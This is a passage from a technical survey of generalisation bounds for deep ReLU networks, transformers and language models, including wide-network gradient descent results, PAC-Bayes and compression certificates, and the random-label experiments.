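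The metric entropy of the ReLU classes in the L2 distance is at most of order (D + ln d)/ε² and at least of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)). The exponents of 1/ε in these bounds almost agree for d = 784 measurements (2 and 1.99) but not for d = 1 (2 and 0.5). For d = 1, Nakhleh and Nowak show that the upper bound is too large. In that case, ReLU classes of every depth fit inside a fixed multiple of the class with one hidden layer, so depth adds almost nothing to the metric entropy.

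This is consistent with well-known examples in which depth helps a great deal, because those examples multiply large weights across layers. The function 2[t]₊ − 4[t − ½]₊ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the unit interval, and applying it ten times in a row gives a zigzag with 512 peaks. The zigzag has slopes of ±1,024, whereas every function in the norm-bounded classes has a slope of at most 1, so the zigzag's norm is at least 1,024. When the input has several measurements, depth can still add new functions, because some pyramid-shaped functions belong to the class with two hidden layers but have an infinite norm with one.

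Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, remove the depth D from the leading term of the generalisation bound for networks in which each layer adds a correction of size proportional to 1/D to its input. As D grows, such a network approaches the solution of a differential equation over a finite time. Each layer increases the complexity by a factor of at most about 1 + a/D, for some constant a, and the product of D such factors is at most eᵃ. The same bound of order 1/√n covers both the finite network and its limit, whereas an earlier analysis of both cases had a rate of n^(−1/4).

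The constant a grows with the square of the limit B on the weights. For the ReLU, the bound contains the factor exp(2TB²), which is 7.4 for T = B = 1 but about 3,000 for T = 1 and B = 2. The bound is proportional to the number of units that each layer passes on. For T = B = 1, inputs of norm 1 with 784 measurements, and a loss with G = 1, its leading term is about 164/√n per unit. With 100 units, this term is below 1 only if there are more than about 270 million examples, whatever the depth.

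## Deep ReLU networks trained by gradient descent

Norm bounds for neural networks apply to a fixed class of networks and do not show whether training stays inside it. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Li, Guo, Lei and Ying address both generalisation within the class and whether gradient descent stays inside it. Their proof combines Rademacher complexity, a covering argument and the theorem for smooth losses to give a bound of order 1/n for deep ReLU networks. The networks must be extremely wide, so that training hardly moves any individual weight.

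### Wide networks that hardly move

The networks have D hidden layers of m units and one output, whose sign is the predicted label. Inputs are d-dimensional vectors of norm 1. All hidden weights start as independent standard normal draws, except that the units of the last hidden layer come in pairs with identical incoming weights. Each layer multiplies its output by √(2/m), which keeps the length of the signal roughly constant. The output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1, with opposite signs within each pair, so the untrained network outputs zero. Gradient descent with step size η then trains the hidden weights to reduce the training risk under the logistic loss.

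A layer of 10,000 units with 10,000 inputs has 100 million weights. If training moves this weight matrix by a Frobenius distance of 100, a typical weight changes by only 0.01. The network's output can still change by about 100, because its gradient with respect to the weights has a norm of about 1. In a wider network, the same distance changes a typical weight even less.

Near the initial weights W⁰, a linear function of the weights therefore approximates the network:

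f_W(x) ≈ ⟨φ(x), W − W⁰⟩.

Here φ(x) is the gradient of the untrained network's output with respect to all the weights, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The predictor is linear, and its features φ(x) do not change during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩, the neural tangent kernel, in 2018. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) explain in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* that it converges to a fixed kernel in the limit of infinite width.

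Pairing the units also makes the gradient at W⁰ zero for every layer except the last hidden one, because the two members of each pair cancel. In the linear approximation, the earlier layers therefore only apply a fixed random transformation to the input.

Li and colleagues assume that the data are separable in this approximation, meaning that some direction U of norm 1 satisfies yᵢ⟨φ(xᵢ), U⟩ ≥ γ for every training example. This γ describes the untrained features, whereas the margin thresholds in earlier sections applied to the trained predictor. The assumption is weak when γ is tiny. Even random labels can be separable with γ = 1/√n, as in the earlier example of orthogonal inputs, and the bound below then gives no guarantee because nγ² = 1.

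### All iterates stay in one ball

The proof compares the network during training with a reference model that nobody computes. For T training steps, its weights are

V = W⁰ + (2 ln T/γ)·U.

In the linear approximation, V classifies every training example with a margin of at least 2 ln T. If the network is wide enough, the approximation error reduces this margin by at most half, so the logistic loss of V on each example is at most ln(1 + 1/T) < 1/T. For γ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the distance from W⁰ to V is 184.

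Since the logistic loss is convex and the network is almost linear near W⁰, the training risk is almost convex there. A gradient step on a convex function moves towards any point with a sufficiently lower value. For small enough step sizes, the precise version here is

‖W(t+1) − V‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − V‖² − η·L̂(W(t)) + 3η·L̂(V).

Let ρ² = ‖W⁰ − V‖² + 3ηT·L̂(V). Summing the inequality over all steps shows that every iterate stays within ρ of V and that the average training risk is at most ρ²/(ηT). In the example, ρ is about 184, and the average training risk is below 0.1 once ηT exceeds about 340,000.

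The hypothesis class is the ball of radius ρ around V. Its radius must not depend on the sample, so Li and colleagues replace L̂(V) with a bound that uses the population risk of V. They get this bound from Bernstein's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account. Bernstein's inequality applies only to a predictor fixed in advance, so U must not depend on the sample. Their assumption covers only the training examples, but the proof needs one direction that works for the distribution. The direction that separates random labels does not meet this requirement.

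### The complexity of the ball

Every network in the ball lies within 2ρ of W⁰, and the features on the training inputs have norm at most √2. The formula for linear predictors therefore bounds the Rademacher complexity of the linear approximation by 2ρ√(2/n), with no factor for width or depth. The hard part of the proof is bounding the approximation error.

The error in the linear approximation comes from ReLU units that switch on or off as the weights move. Suppose the weights move a distance R. The estimates below leave out depth and logarithms. A unit switches only if its input started within some small κ of zero or changed by more than κ. About κm of the m units are in the first group. The squared changes add up to about R², so at most R²/κ² units are in the second. The two counts are equal when κ = (R²/m)^(1/3), so a share of about R^(2/3)/m^(1/3) of the units switches. The gradient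 changes by the square root of this share, so over a distance R the approximation is off by about R^(4/3)/m^(1/6).

Depth makes generalisation error harder to bound, because a change in one layer passes through all later ones. For a given input, a ReLU network is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices, whose entries are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. A scaled random weight matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2√2, so multiplying the spectral norms of ten layers gives about 32,768. This bound is far too loose, because a single vector is very unlikely to be stretched by the maximum factor in every layer.

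Each layer preserves the length of a fixed vector up to a factor of about 1 + 1/D. A union bound extends this to all vectors with at most about m/(D² ln m) non-zero entries. Any other vector splits into about D² ln m of these sparse vectors, so the whole product stretches it by at most a factor of order D√(ln m). The matrices that record which units have switched are also sparse. Each additional one in a product contributes a factor of order 1/D, which offsets the number of layers where it could occur. The approximation error is therefore of order D^(8/3)R^(4/3)/m^(1/6), up to logarithmic factors, and does not grow exponentially with depth.

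If the width is large enough to push this error below 1/√n, the ball has complexity of order ρ/√n. The theorem for smooth losses requires the worst-case complexity over all inputs, whereas Li and colleagues define complexity using only the training inputs. This gap can probably be closed, since Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar approximation result for all inputs of norm 1 at once in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*.

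### A cover for the largest loss

The bound in the smooth-loss theorem also depends on b, the largest loss that any network in the ball can have on any input. Earlier work bounded the change in the output layer by layer, which gave a factor Cᴰ for some constant C. Li and colleagues cover the sphere of inputs with points 1/(Cᴰ√m) apart and apply the sparse-matrix argument at these points. Between the points, the small spacing cancels the factor Cᴰ.

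The cover has at most (1 + 2Cᴰ√m)ᵈ points, which is about e^14,110 for ten layers, a million units, 784 measurements and C = 2√2. The union bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, so the width must grow by a factor of order 14,000, and the exponential dependence on D becomes linear. Outputs in the ball are therefore at most of order D²ρ, up to logarithms.

### The resulting rate

The theorem for smooth losses bounds the population risk of every network in the ball by twice its training risk plus terms of order ρ²/n and b/n. Li and colleagues bound b by order D⁴ρ² and ρ² by order D²/γ². With ηT of order n, the average population risk over all training steps is at most of order

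D⁶/(nγ²),

up to logarithms. This also bounds the average error rate, since any misclassified example has a logistic loss of at least ln 2. It does not guarantee anything about the last step in particular.

The factor 1/(nγ²) is the best possible rate for linear classifiers with margin γ, up to logarithms. The factor D⁶ is not tight, even within this proof. The logistic loss has slope at most 1, so outputs of order D²ρ imply that b is of order D²ρ, not D⁴ρ². Combining this with the sharper estimate that ρ² is of order 1/γ² + D²/γ replaces D⁶/γ² with 1/γ² + D²/γ + D³/√γ. For ten layers and γ = 0.1, this reduces the value from 100 million to about 4,300.

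Li and colleagues compare their result with four earlier ones. Lei, Wang, Ying and Zhou obtained the rate 1/n for networks with one hidden layer. Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu extended the slower rate to deep ReLU networks. *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) proved the 1/n rate for deep networks with smooth activations. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

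| Result | Network | Width | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | One hidden layer, ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Lei, Wang, Ying and Zhou | One hidden layer, ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | D²²/γ⁸ | D^(3/2)/(γ√n) |
| Taheri and colleagues | Deep, smooth activation | 1/γ^(6D+4) | e^(O(D))/(γ²n) |
| Li and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | D¹⁶/γ⁸ | D⁶/(γ²n) |

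For one hidden layer, γ = 0.1 and a million examples, changing the rate from 1/√n to 1/n reduces the bound from 0.1 to 0.0001. Replacing exponential dependence on depth with polynomial dependence helps only for fairly deep networks. If the exponential factor is exactly eᴰ, it is smaller than D⁶ for every depth from 2 to 16. The bound also has the very large constants of the smooth-loss theorem.

### How wide is wide enough?

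For ten layers and γ = 0.1, the width D¹⁶/γ⁸ is 10²⁴ units per layer, and the number of weights per layer is the square of that. This width is enough for the result on training risk, but the bound on population risk requires a further factor of n³d. The n³ arises because the approximation error shrinks like 1/m^(1/6) and must fall below 1/√n. With n = 10,000 examples and d = 784 measurements, the required width is about 8 × 10³⁸, and the omitted factor (ln T)⁸ multiplies it by another 50 million at T = 10,000. Even one hidden layer would need about 8 × 10²² units before logarithmic factors.

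These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Li and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 units on artificial data, in which the label depends on two of the d measurements and the others are noise. For these data γ is of order 1/d, so the theory predicts an error of order d²/n. They measured about 0.15d²/n. For d = 6 and n = 64 the theorem would require more than 10¹² units. The experiment supports the rate in n and d for shallow networks but does not test the dependence on depth.

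Zhou and colleagues extend the approach to regression with the squared loss, where labels may be noisy and no separability assumption is needed. They compare the trained network with gradient descent on the neural tangent kernel, so their proof does not need a uniform bound over a ball. The excess risk, measured against the best possible predictor, is of order n^(−2s/(2s+c)), up to logarithmic factors, where s measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel and c, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the kernel's function space is. For s = 1/2 and c = 1 this is 1/√n, the best possible rate for kernel methods under the same conditions. The width is again polynomial in D, n and d, but for ten layers, 784 measurements and 10,000 examples it is about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

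### Training that changes the features

Both results show that very wide deep networks can match kernel methods. They cannot show an advantage over them, because they hold only where the network behaves like a kernel method. In practice, networks have moderate widths, and training changes the features in their hidden layers.

This can matter a lot when the target depends on the d measurements only through a few hidden directions. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with one hidden layer can learn a broad class of such polynomials from roughly d examples, about as few as any method could use. Gradient descent first turns the hidden weights towards the relevant directions, and a second stage fits the output weights. Stopping the first stage too early leaves too much noise in the weights,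 and stopping too late lets every unit align with the strongest direction.

A kernel that treats all directions alike cannot turn its features toward the hidden directions. To learn a cubic polynomial of 100 measurements, it must in effect estimate about 170,000 coefficients. The analysis of hidden directions also relies on simplifications, including normally distributed inputs and separate training of the two layers, but it covers a kind of learning that the fixed-feature approximation rules out.

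### The set an algorithm can reach

The ball around V contains every network that gradient descent visits and many that it never would. *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity* (Sachs, van Erven and colleagues, 2023) defines a much smaller set, using the training sample and an imaginary second sample of the same size n. Choosing the i-th example from one sample or the other, for each i, gives 2ⁿ mixed samples, and the set consists of the algorithm's outputs on all of them. For a deterministic algorithm, the expected generalisation gap is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses of these outputs on the training sample.

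The proof is the symmetrisation argument with the supremum taken over this set instead of the whole class. For the shopper who always returns the rule from the book, the set has one member, so its complexity and the expected gap are both zero. The shopper who memorises a list of mangoes and calls all others bad can get any combination of losses on the good mangoes in the sample. If half the mangoes are good, the complexity is 1/4, and the bound of 0.5 equals the actual gap. The ordinary bound for the class of all labellings would be 1 for both shoppers.

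It is difficult to bound the complexity of this set without running the algorithm 2ⁿ times. It is easy, however, when the algorithm's output depends on only k of its n training examples. The set then has at most one member for each way to pick k of the 2n examples, and Massart's lemma applies. For k = 10 and n = 10,000, the expected gap is at most 0.13.

Sachs and colleagues also study stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, for smooth and strongly convex losses. Each step shrinks the distance between any two weight vectors by a fixed factor, so early examples hardly affect the result. If the factor is 0.9, only about the last 94 steps matter for 10,000 examples and weights within a distance of 1. At most 2⁹⁴ outputs are then enough to cover all the possible outputs, whatever the number of parameters. For a loss in [0, 1], the main term of the bound is 0.32. With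 a factor of 0.99 it is 1.05, so the bound is vacuous. The losses of neural networks are not strongly convex in the weights, so this result does not apply to them.

### A single optimiser step

Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, apply Rademacher complexity to one training step instead of a trained predictor. They fix the current weights and consider the set of updates u that an optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which rescales each weight's update using past gradients, could make from the next batch of k examples. Let ξᵢ be the gradient on example i minus the average gradient over the population. The directional Rademacher complexity is the expected value of

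sup_u | (1/k) Σᵢ σᵢ ξᵢ·u |.

If only one update were possible, this complexity would be at most the standard error of the estimated slope in that direction. For a set of updates, twice the complexity bounds the expected error of the estimated slope along whichever update the optimiser picks, even though it picks using the same batch. Combined with a limit on the curvature of the loss, this gives a lower bound on how much one step reduces the population loss. The theory does not bound the gap between training and population risk, and it assumes fresh examples at every step.

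In a regression problem with a three-parameter network, Rana and colleagues found that the optimiser with the lower directional complexity also had the lower loss late in training in all six settings tested. They had chosen these settings because the rankings by complexity and loss agreed in preliminary runs, so the result does not show how often they agree in general. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by training about 16 million added weights. Every ten steps, a heuristic selected the optimiser with the larger estimated loss reduction minus a complexity penalty. After 100 steps, the loss averaged over five runs was 1.09, compared with 1.17 for Adam and 1.29 for stochastic gradient descent, with no reported uncertainty. Each selection required at least 256 extra evaluations of the model on single sequences, while training used only ten sequences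 between selections.

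## Transformers and language models

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of T vectors, usually one for each token (a word or part of a word). Its characteristic operation, attention, replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. To update the vector x_τ at position τ, an attention head computes a score x_τᵀW_QK x_t for every position t. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by a second matrix W_V and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. A layer usually adds up several heads. The size of the matrices depends on the dimension d of the vectors but not on T, so the same matrices can process sequences of any length.

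### Why sequence length hardly matters

Suppose we replace W_QK with a nearby matrix from a cover, and every score changes by at most ε. Since the head sums over T positions, the error might be expected to grow with T. But if a and a′ are the softmax weights for two lists of scores s and s′, then

Σ_t |a_t − a′_t| ≤ 2 max_t |s_t − s′_t|.

If the vectors have norm at most 1, their weighted average therefore changes by at most 2ε, regardless of sequence length.

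Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, used this inequality to bound the covering number of an attention head. Only the largest score error matters, so the cover must be accurate in the L∞ distance on the nT token vectors of the training sample. For norm-bounded linear maps, the metric entropy in this distance grows only logarithmically with the number of points. The entropy of the head is therefore of order ln(nT)/ε², times a factor that depends on d and the weight norms. With n = 10,000 sequences, raising T from 1,000 to a million increases ln(nT) from 16 to 23 and the Rademacher complexity bound by about 20%. The result assumes that the vectors marking each token's position are fixed. If training adjusts them, the entropy could grow linearly with T.

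Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers to compute the logical AND of three hidden positions in a string of random bits. A string of 400 bits has 10.6 million possible triples of positions, and each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so no method can identify the triple reliably with fewer than about 24 examples. The transformer overfitted with 100 examples and learned the rule with 200. The number of examples it needed grew more slowly than the length of the string.

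*Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Trauger and Tewari, 2023) removed the logarithm of T, the number of tokens. Consider d × d matrices whose entries have absolute values summing to at most B. Maurey's sampling argument, applied to the entries, gives a finite set of matrices such that every matrix of this kind is within ε of a member of the set in Frobenius norm. This cover is accurate for every input of norm at most 1, so its size does not depend on T. The entropy is at most (B²/ε²) ln(2d² + 1), or about 1,400 for B = 1, d = 768 and ε = 0.1.

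The drawback is a stricter norm. An identity matrix with 768 rows has a spectral norm of 1, but its entries add up to 768, which makes the entropy bound about 590,000 times as large as for B = 1. For a network with one layer, Trauger and Tewari treat the output matrices as weighted votes, so W_QK is the only matrix they need to cover. Dudley's integral then gives a rate of (ln n)/√n. Truong's *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers* (2024) improves this to 1/√n and adds bounds that use the ranks of the matrices.

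### Depth and the spectrum of the weights

In deeper networks, an error in one layer passes through all the later ones. Suppose the vectors entering a layer have norm at most 1 and each changes by at most ε. Their average then changes by up to ε directly. Each score changes by up to 2B_QK·ε, where B_QK is the spectral norm of W_QK, because both x_τ and x_t have changed, and the softmax inequality doubles this. The average can therefore change by (1 + 4B_QK)ε in total. Trauger and Tewari's bound for deep transformers contains this factor for every layer. If all the spectral norms are 1, an error in the first of 12 layers can grow by a factor of 5¹¹, or about 49 million. (Edelman and colleagues write that spectral norms of at most 1 avoid exponential growth with depth, but this factor is 5 in that case.)

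Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, reduce this growth by using the singular values of each trained matrix, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. They split the matrix into a part with the large singular values and a remainder. The first part has low rank, so they can bound its covering number by counting parameters. The entropy of this cover depends only logarithmically on its accuracy, so even an amplification of 49 million adds little to the entropy. The remainder has a small Frobenius norm, and they cover it with a norm-based bound.

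The bound measures the complexity of each matrix by the sum of its singular values raised to the power p, where p is between 0 and 2. This sum is the rank at p = 0 and the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. Because the bound holds for all p simultaneously, we can choose the best p for each matrix after training. If all matrices have rank r, the leading term at p = 0 is of order D√(rd·ln(nT)/n), which has no exponential factor in the depth D. For 12 layers, d = 768, r = 64 and ten million sequences of 512 tokens, this term is about 4 before constants, so the bound is still vacuous.

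Sakai and Imaizumi compared the leading factor of their bound with that of Edelman and colleagues' bound on several published sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model. Their own factor grew much more slowly with depth and width. These factors leave out constants and logarithms, so the comparison shows how the bounds scale but gives no guarantee for any of the models. The theory also assumes one attention head per layer and limits on the spectral norms fixed before training.

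### A faster rate, with a problem

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for a rate of 1/n by means of offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a quadratic penalty inside the supremum. For a G-Lipschitz loss and a class that contains the best predictor, they bound the expected excess risk of the training-risk minimiser by

(2M/n)(1 + ln N(ε)) + 8Gε,

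where N(ε) is the L∞ covering number on the sample and M is 2G times the sum of two limits, one on the outputs of the network and one on those of the best predictor. They extend the result to several heads and layers, and to inputs without a fixed limit on their size.

The rate at which the bound shrinks with n depends on how the entropy grows as ε decreases. If the entropy grows like the number of parameters times ln(1/ε), choosing ε = 1/n gives a bound of order 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. If a norm-based entropy grows like 1/ε², the best ε is of order n^(−1/3), and so is the bound. For a million examples this is 0.01 before constants, worse than the 0.001 from the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

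The theorem also cannot hold for the absolute loss, which it is meant to cover. Suppose that every input is the same and the label is +1 with probability 0.5005 and −1 otherwise. The best prediction is +1. With a million examples, there is a 16% chance that most labels in the sample are −1, in which case the minimiser predicts −1 and has an excess risk of 0.002. The expected excess risk is therefore about 0.0003, but the theorem's bound is at most 0.00013 for predictions between −1 and 1. Noise of this kind limits the rate to 1/√n, so a rate of 1/n needs an assumption that excludes such noise, such as the Bernstein condition.

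### Longer strings than in training

The bounds so far assume that new sequences come from the same distribution as the training sequences and so have similar lengths. A guarantee for longer sequences needs a different argument, and for some transformers no such guarantee can be computed. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with two or more layers in which the precision of the attention computation grows with the length of the input. It shows that no algorithm can take the size of such a network and compute a length for which correctness on all strings up to that length guarantees correctness on every longer string. Such an algorithm could also be used to decide whether any given polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, which is known to be impossible. If the precision is fixed, a length exponential in the size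 of the network is enough, and in the worst case necessary.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies transformers with fixed precision and no position encodings. It assumes that a "teacher" transformer produced the labels and that a "student" of at least the same size fits all of them. As a string gets longer, a machine that tracks whether the two networks still agree can never return to a state it has left. It therefore changes state at most C times, where C depends on the two networks, and if the networks agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings.

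In a random string over an alphabet of s equally likely letters, each letter advances the machine with probability at least 1/s until the machine reaches a final state. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. With n training strings of length up to K, the error rate on strings of any greater length is at most of order p/(n·a(K)), where p is the number of parameters.

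For example, take two letters and C = 20. At K = 20, a(K) is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. At K = 40 it is 0.56, so doubling the length of the strings reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 590,000. Increasing K to 60 reduces the remaining number by less than half. Experiments on artificial languages, with test strings five times as long as the training strings, agreed with the predicted advantage of long strings. The numbers in the theorem do not apply to real language models, whose tokens are far from uniformly random. C is also extremely large for these models, because one of the two formulas for it contains the number of representable values raised to a power larger than the dimension of a head, and the other grows very rapidly with the size of the alphabet.

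### What counts as an example

Language models learn to predict the next token, and it is not obvious what the sample size n should be. A corpus of a million documents with 1,000 tokens each contains a billion predictions, but the tokens within a document depend on each other, and Hoeffding's inequality and symmetrisation both require independent examples. If we count documents, n is a million, and a bound of order 1/√n is about 32 times larger than it would be if we could count tokens.

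One approach is to cut the corpus into chunks and draw some at random. The draws are then independent, but the population is the corpus, so the guarantee applies to the rest of the corpus, not to language in general.

Another approach keeps the tokens in order. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) subtracts from each token's loss its expected value given all the earlier tokens. The differences are not independent, but each has mean zero given the past, which is enough for Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for such sequences. In the resulting bound, n is the number of tokens. However, the bound applies to the average loss over new draws of each next token after the contexts in the training text. If the text contains "The capital of France is", the guarantee covers other words that might have followed, but not a question about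 Spain that never appeared.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) covers new text by assuming that the tokens form a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the current state. For N sequences of T tokens, the expected gap is proportional to √(τ/(NT)), where τ measures how many steps the chain takes to become nearly independent of its past. If τ is 100, a billion tokens count as ten million independent examples. But changing one token also affects the predictions for up to ρ later tokens, where ρ is the number of preceding tokens the model uses, and this adds a factor that grows like 1 + 2ρ. For ρ = 1,000 the factor is 2,001, far more than the gain of 32 from counting tokens instead of sequences.

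A separate difficulty is that the cross-entropy loss used to train language models has no upper limit. The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A model that assigns probability zero to a token that sometimes occurs has infinite population risk, even if its loss on a finite sample is finite. The usual remedy is to mix the model's prediction with a small share α of the uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary. The loss is then at most log₂(V/α), which is 22 bits for V = 50,000 and α = 0.01. The mixing adds at most 0.015 bits per token to the training loss, but it multiplies the confidence term by 22. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous.

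The complexity term does not require an upper bound on the loss, because Trauger and Tewari show that cross-entropy (with natural logarithms) changes by at most √2 times the change in the score vector. But this vector has one score per token in the vocabulary, so for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Foster and Rakhlin's contraction result multiplies the complexity by at least √50,000, or about 224.

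### Counting bits instead of measuring norms

Most guarantees for large models that are numerically informative use neither Rademacher complexity nor covering numbers. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") start from a prior P, a probability distribution over predictors that we fix before seeing the data. The learning method returns another distribution Q, and each prediction uses a fresh random draw from Q. For a loss in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

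L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ),

where L(Q) and L̂(Q) are average risks over the draws. KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over draws f from Q, measures how far Q has moved from the prior.

Suppose P adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each initial weight of a network, and Q adds the same noise to each trained weight. KL(Q‖P) is then the squared distance between the initial and trained weights, divided by 2 × 0.01². If that distance is 1, the KL divergence is 5,000, however many weights there are. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.22. Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for small neural networks in 2017 by searching for the Q that made the bound smallest. These bounds apply to the network with noise added to its weights, so they are useful only if the noise does little harm.

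If Q is a single predictor f, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(f)), and the result is essentially the finite-class bound with unequal shares of δ. A suitable prior favours predictors with short descriptions. If f takes C bits to describe, the bound on the gap is

√( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where 2 ln C pays for not fixing the length in advance. With n = 456,285, the size of a set of mathematics problems described below, and C = 5,000, the gap is at most 0.062. Describing four billion weights with 16 bits each would make it 220. The description therefore has to be very short, which is possible if it only records how training changed a model that was fixed beforehand.

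Lotfi and colleagues used this method in 2024 to obtain non-vacuous bounds for language models such as GPT-2. They restricted the weight updates to a small number of adjustable values, which they then rounded. The bounds apply to the compressed model, which performs noticeably worse than one trained without the restriction.

### Prompts and reinforcement learning

A prompt is a particularly short description of a classifier. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* takes the set of all prompts for a fixed language model as the hypothesis class, and uses the probability that a language model assigns to a prompt's text as the prior. The paper tests the resulting bound on classifying online comments as hate speech, with at most 160 labelled examples per prompt. Minimising the bound gave the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 0.468 on the error rate at 90% confidence and a measured test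 error of 0.112. Searching for accuracy alone gave a much longer prompt, with a bound of 1.63 and a test error of 0.141.

The bound of 0.468 is only slightly below the 0.5 error of random guessing, but it comes from very few examples and applies to the unmodified language model. It requires the prior to be independent of the labelled comments, but these are public, so the model may have seen them during its training.

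Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained much tighter bounds for a common way of training models to reason, in which the model generates answers and a program checks them, for example by running tests on generated code. The model's sampling adds randomness that depends on its weights, so they rewrote the sampling to draw random numbers from a fixed distribution and make the answer a deterministic function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights.

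The bound does not depend on how training found the final model, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with a large adjustable update to Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights. They then trained a "student" with a tiny update to imitate the teacher, and rounded each adjustable value to one of five levels. The student's update took about 15,000 times fewer bits than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

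In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the original model's. The guarantee covers new problems from the same source as the training problems. It also assumes that the original model does not depend on those problems, which again may not be true for public datasets. It is unknown whether such short updates would be enough for models a hundred times larger.

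### Certificates for unmodified models

All the compression results give guarantees for a simplified model. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) transfers such a guarantee to the original model. If the original makes a mistake, either the simplified model makes one too or the two models disagree. The error rate of the original is therefore at most that of the simplified model plus the rate of disagreement, which we can estimate on new, unlabelled examples. For instance, a certified error of 10% and a disagreement rate of at most 3% give a bound of 13%. The paper applies this method to image classifiers and to versions of BERT and GPT-2 that classify product reviews. The method works only if a simple model can closely imitate the large one.

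Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, describe a language model's internal states without changing the model. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The hypothesis class contains one predictor for each choice of P features, and the finite-class bound applies to new text. For GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, the bound is better than random guessing once there are about 50,000 text samples.

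Since the language model is already fixed, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this gives a tighter bound than theirs. With 50,000 samples and a loss range of 22 bits, Hoeffding's term is 0.12 bits, while choosing 10,000 features from a dictionary of 25,000 gives a term of about 9.7 bits. They accept the looser bound because it links generalisation to the number of features in use.

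Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report upper bounds on the error of 30 unmodified image classifiers with up to 600 million weights. One classifier has an error of 0.2 on validation images and an upper bound of 0.3. Than and Phan divide the input space into regions and compute the bound on the gap between training error and true error from the number of training images in each region. This calculation does not use the network or the training method, although the theorem allows the network to depend on the training images.

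Such a theorem cannot be correct, because a classifier that memorises its training images violates it. With 1.2 million images spread evenly over 200 regions, the formula limits the generalisation gap to about 0.27 with more than 90% confidence. A classifier that memorises the training images and guesses on all others has no training errors, but with 1,000 classes it is wrong on nearly all new images. The proof wrongly treats the network as fixed while the training images vary, even though the network was chosen using those images. For a network that is fixed, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 50,000 standard validation images gives an error bound of 0.206 when the measured error is 0.2.

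## Whether uniform convergence can explain deep learning

Ordinary image networks can memorise their training data, as the classifier that refutes Than and Phan's theorem does. This discovery started a long argument about whether uniform convergence, which most of the bounds so far rest on, can explain why large networks predict well.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, and again with every label replaced by a random one of the ten classes. On the random labels, a small version of the Inception network with 1.65 million weights classified every training image correctly but only 9.78% of the test images, no better than guessing. On the correct labels, the same architecture without regularisation also fitted every training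 image, but classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. The generalisation gap was therefore about 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with correct labels, although the network, optimiser and settings were the same.

The result held on ImageNet, which is larger and has 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels, and still fitted about 90% with dropout and weight decay. Networks also fitted images of pure random noise. But AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

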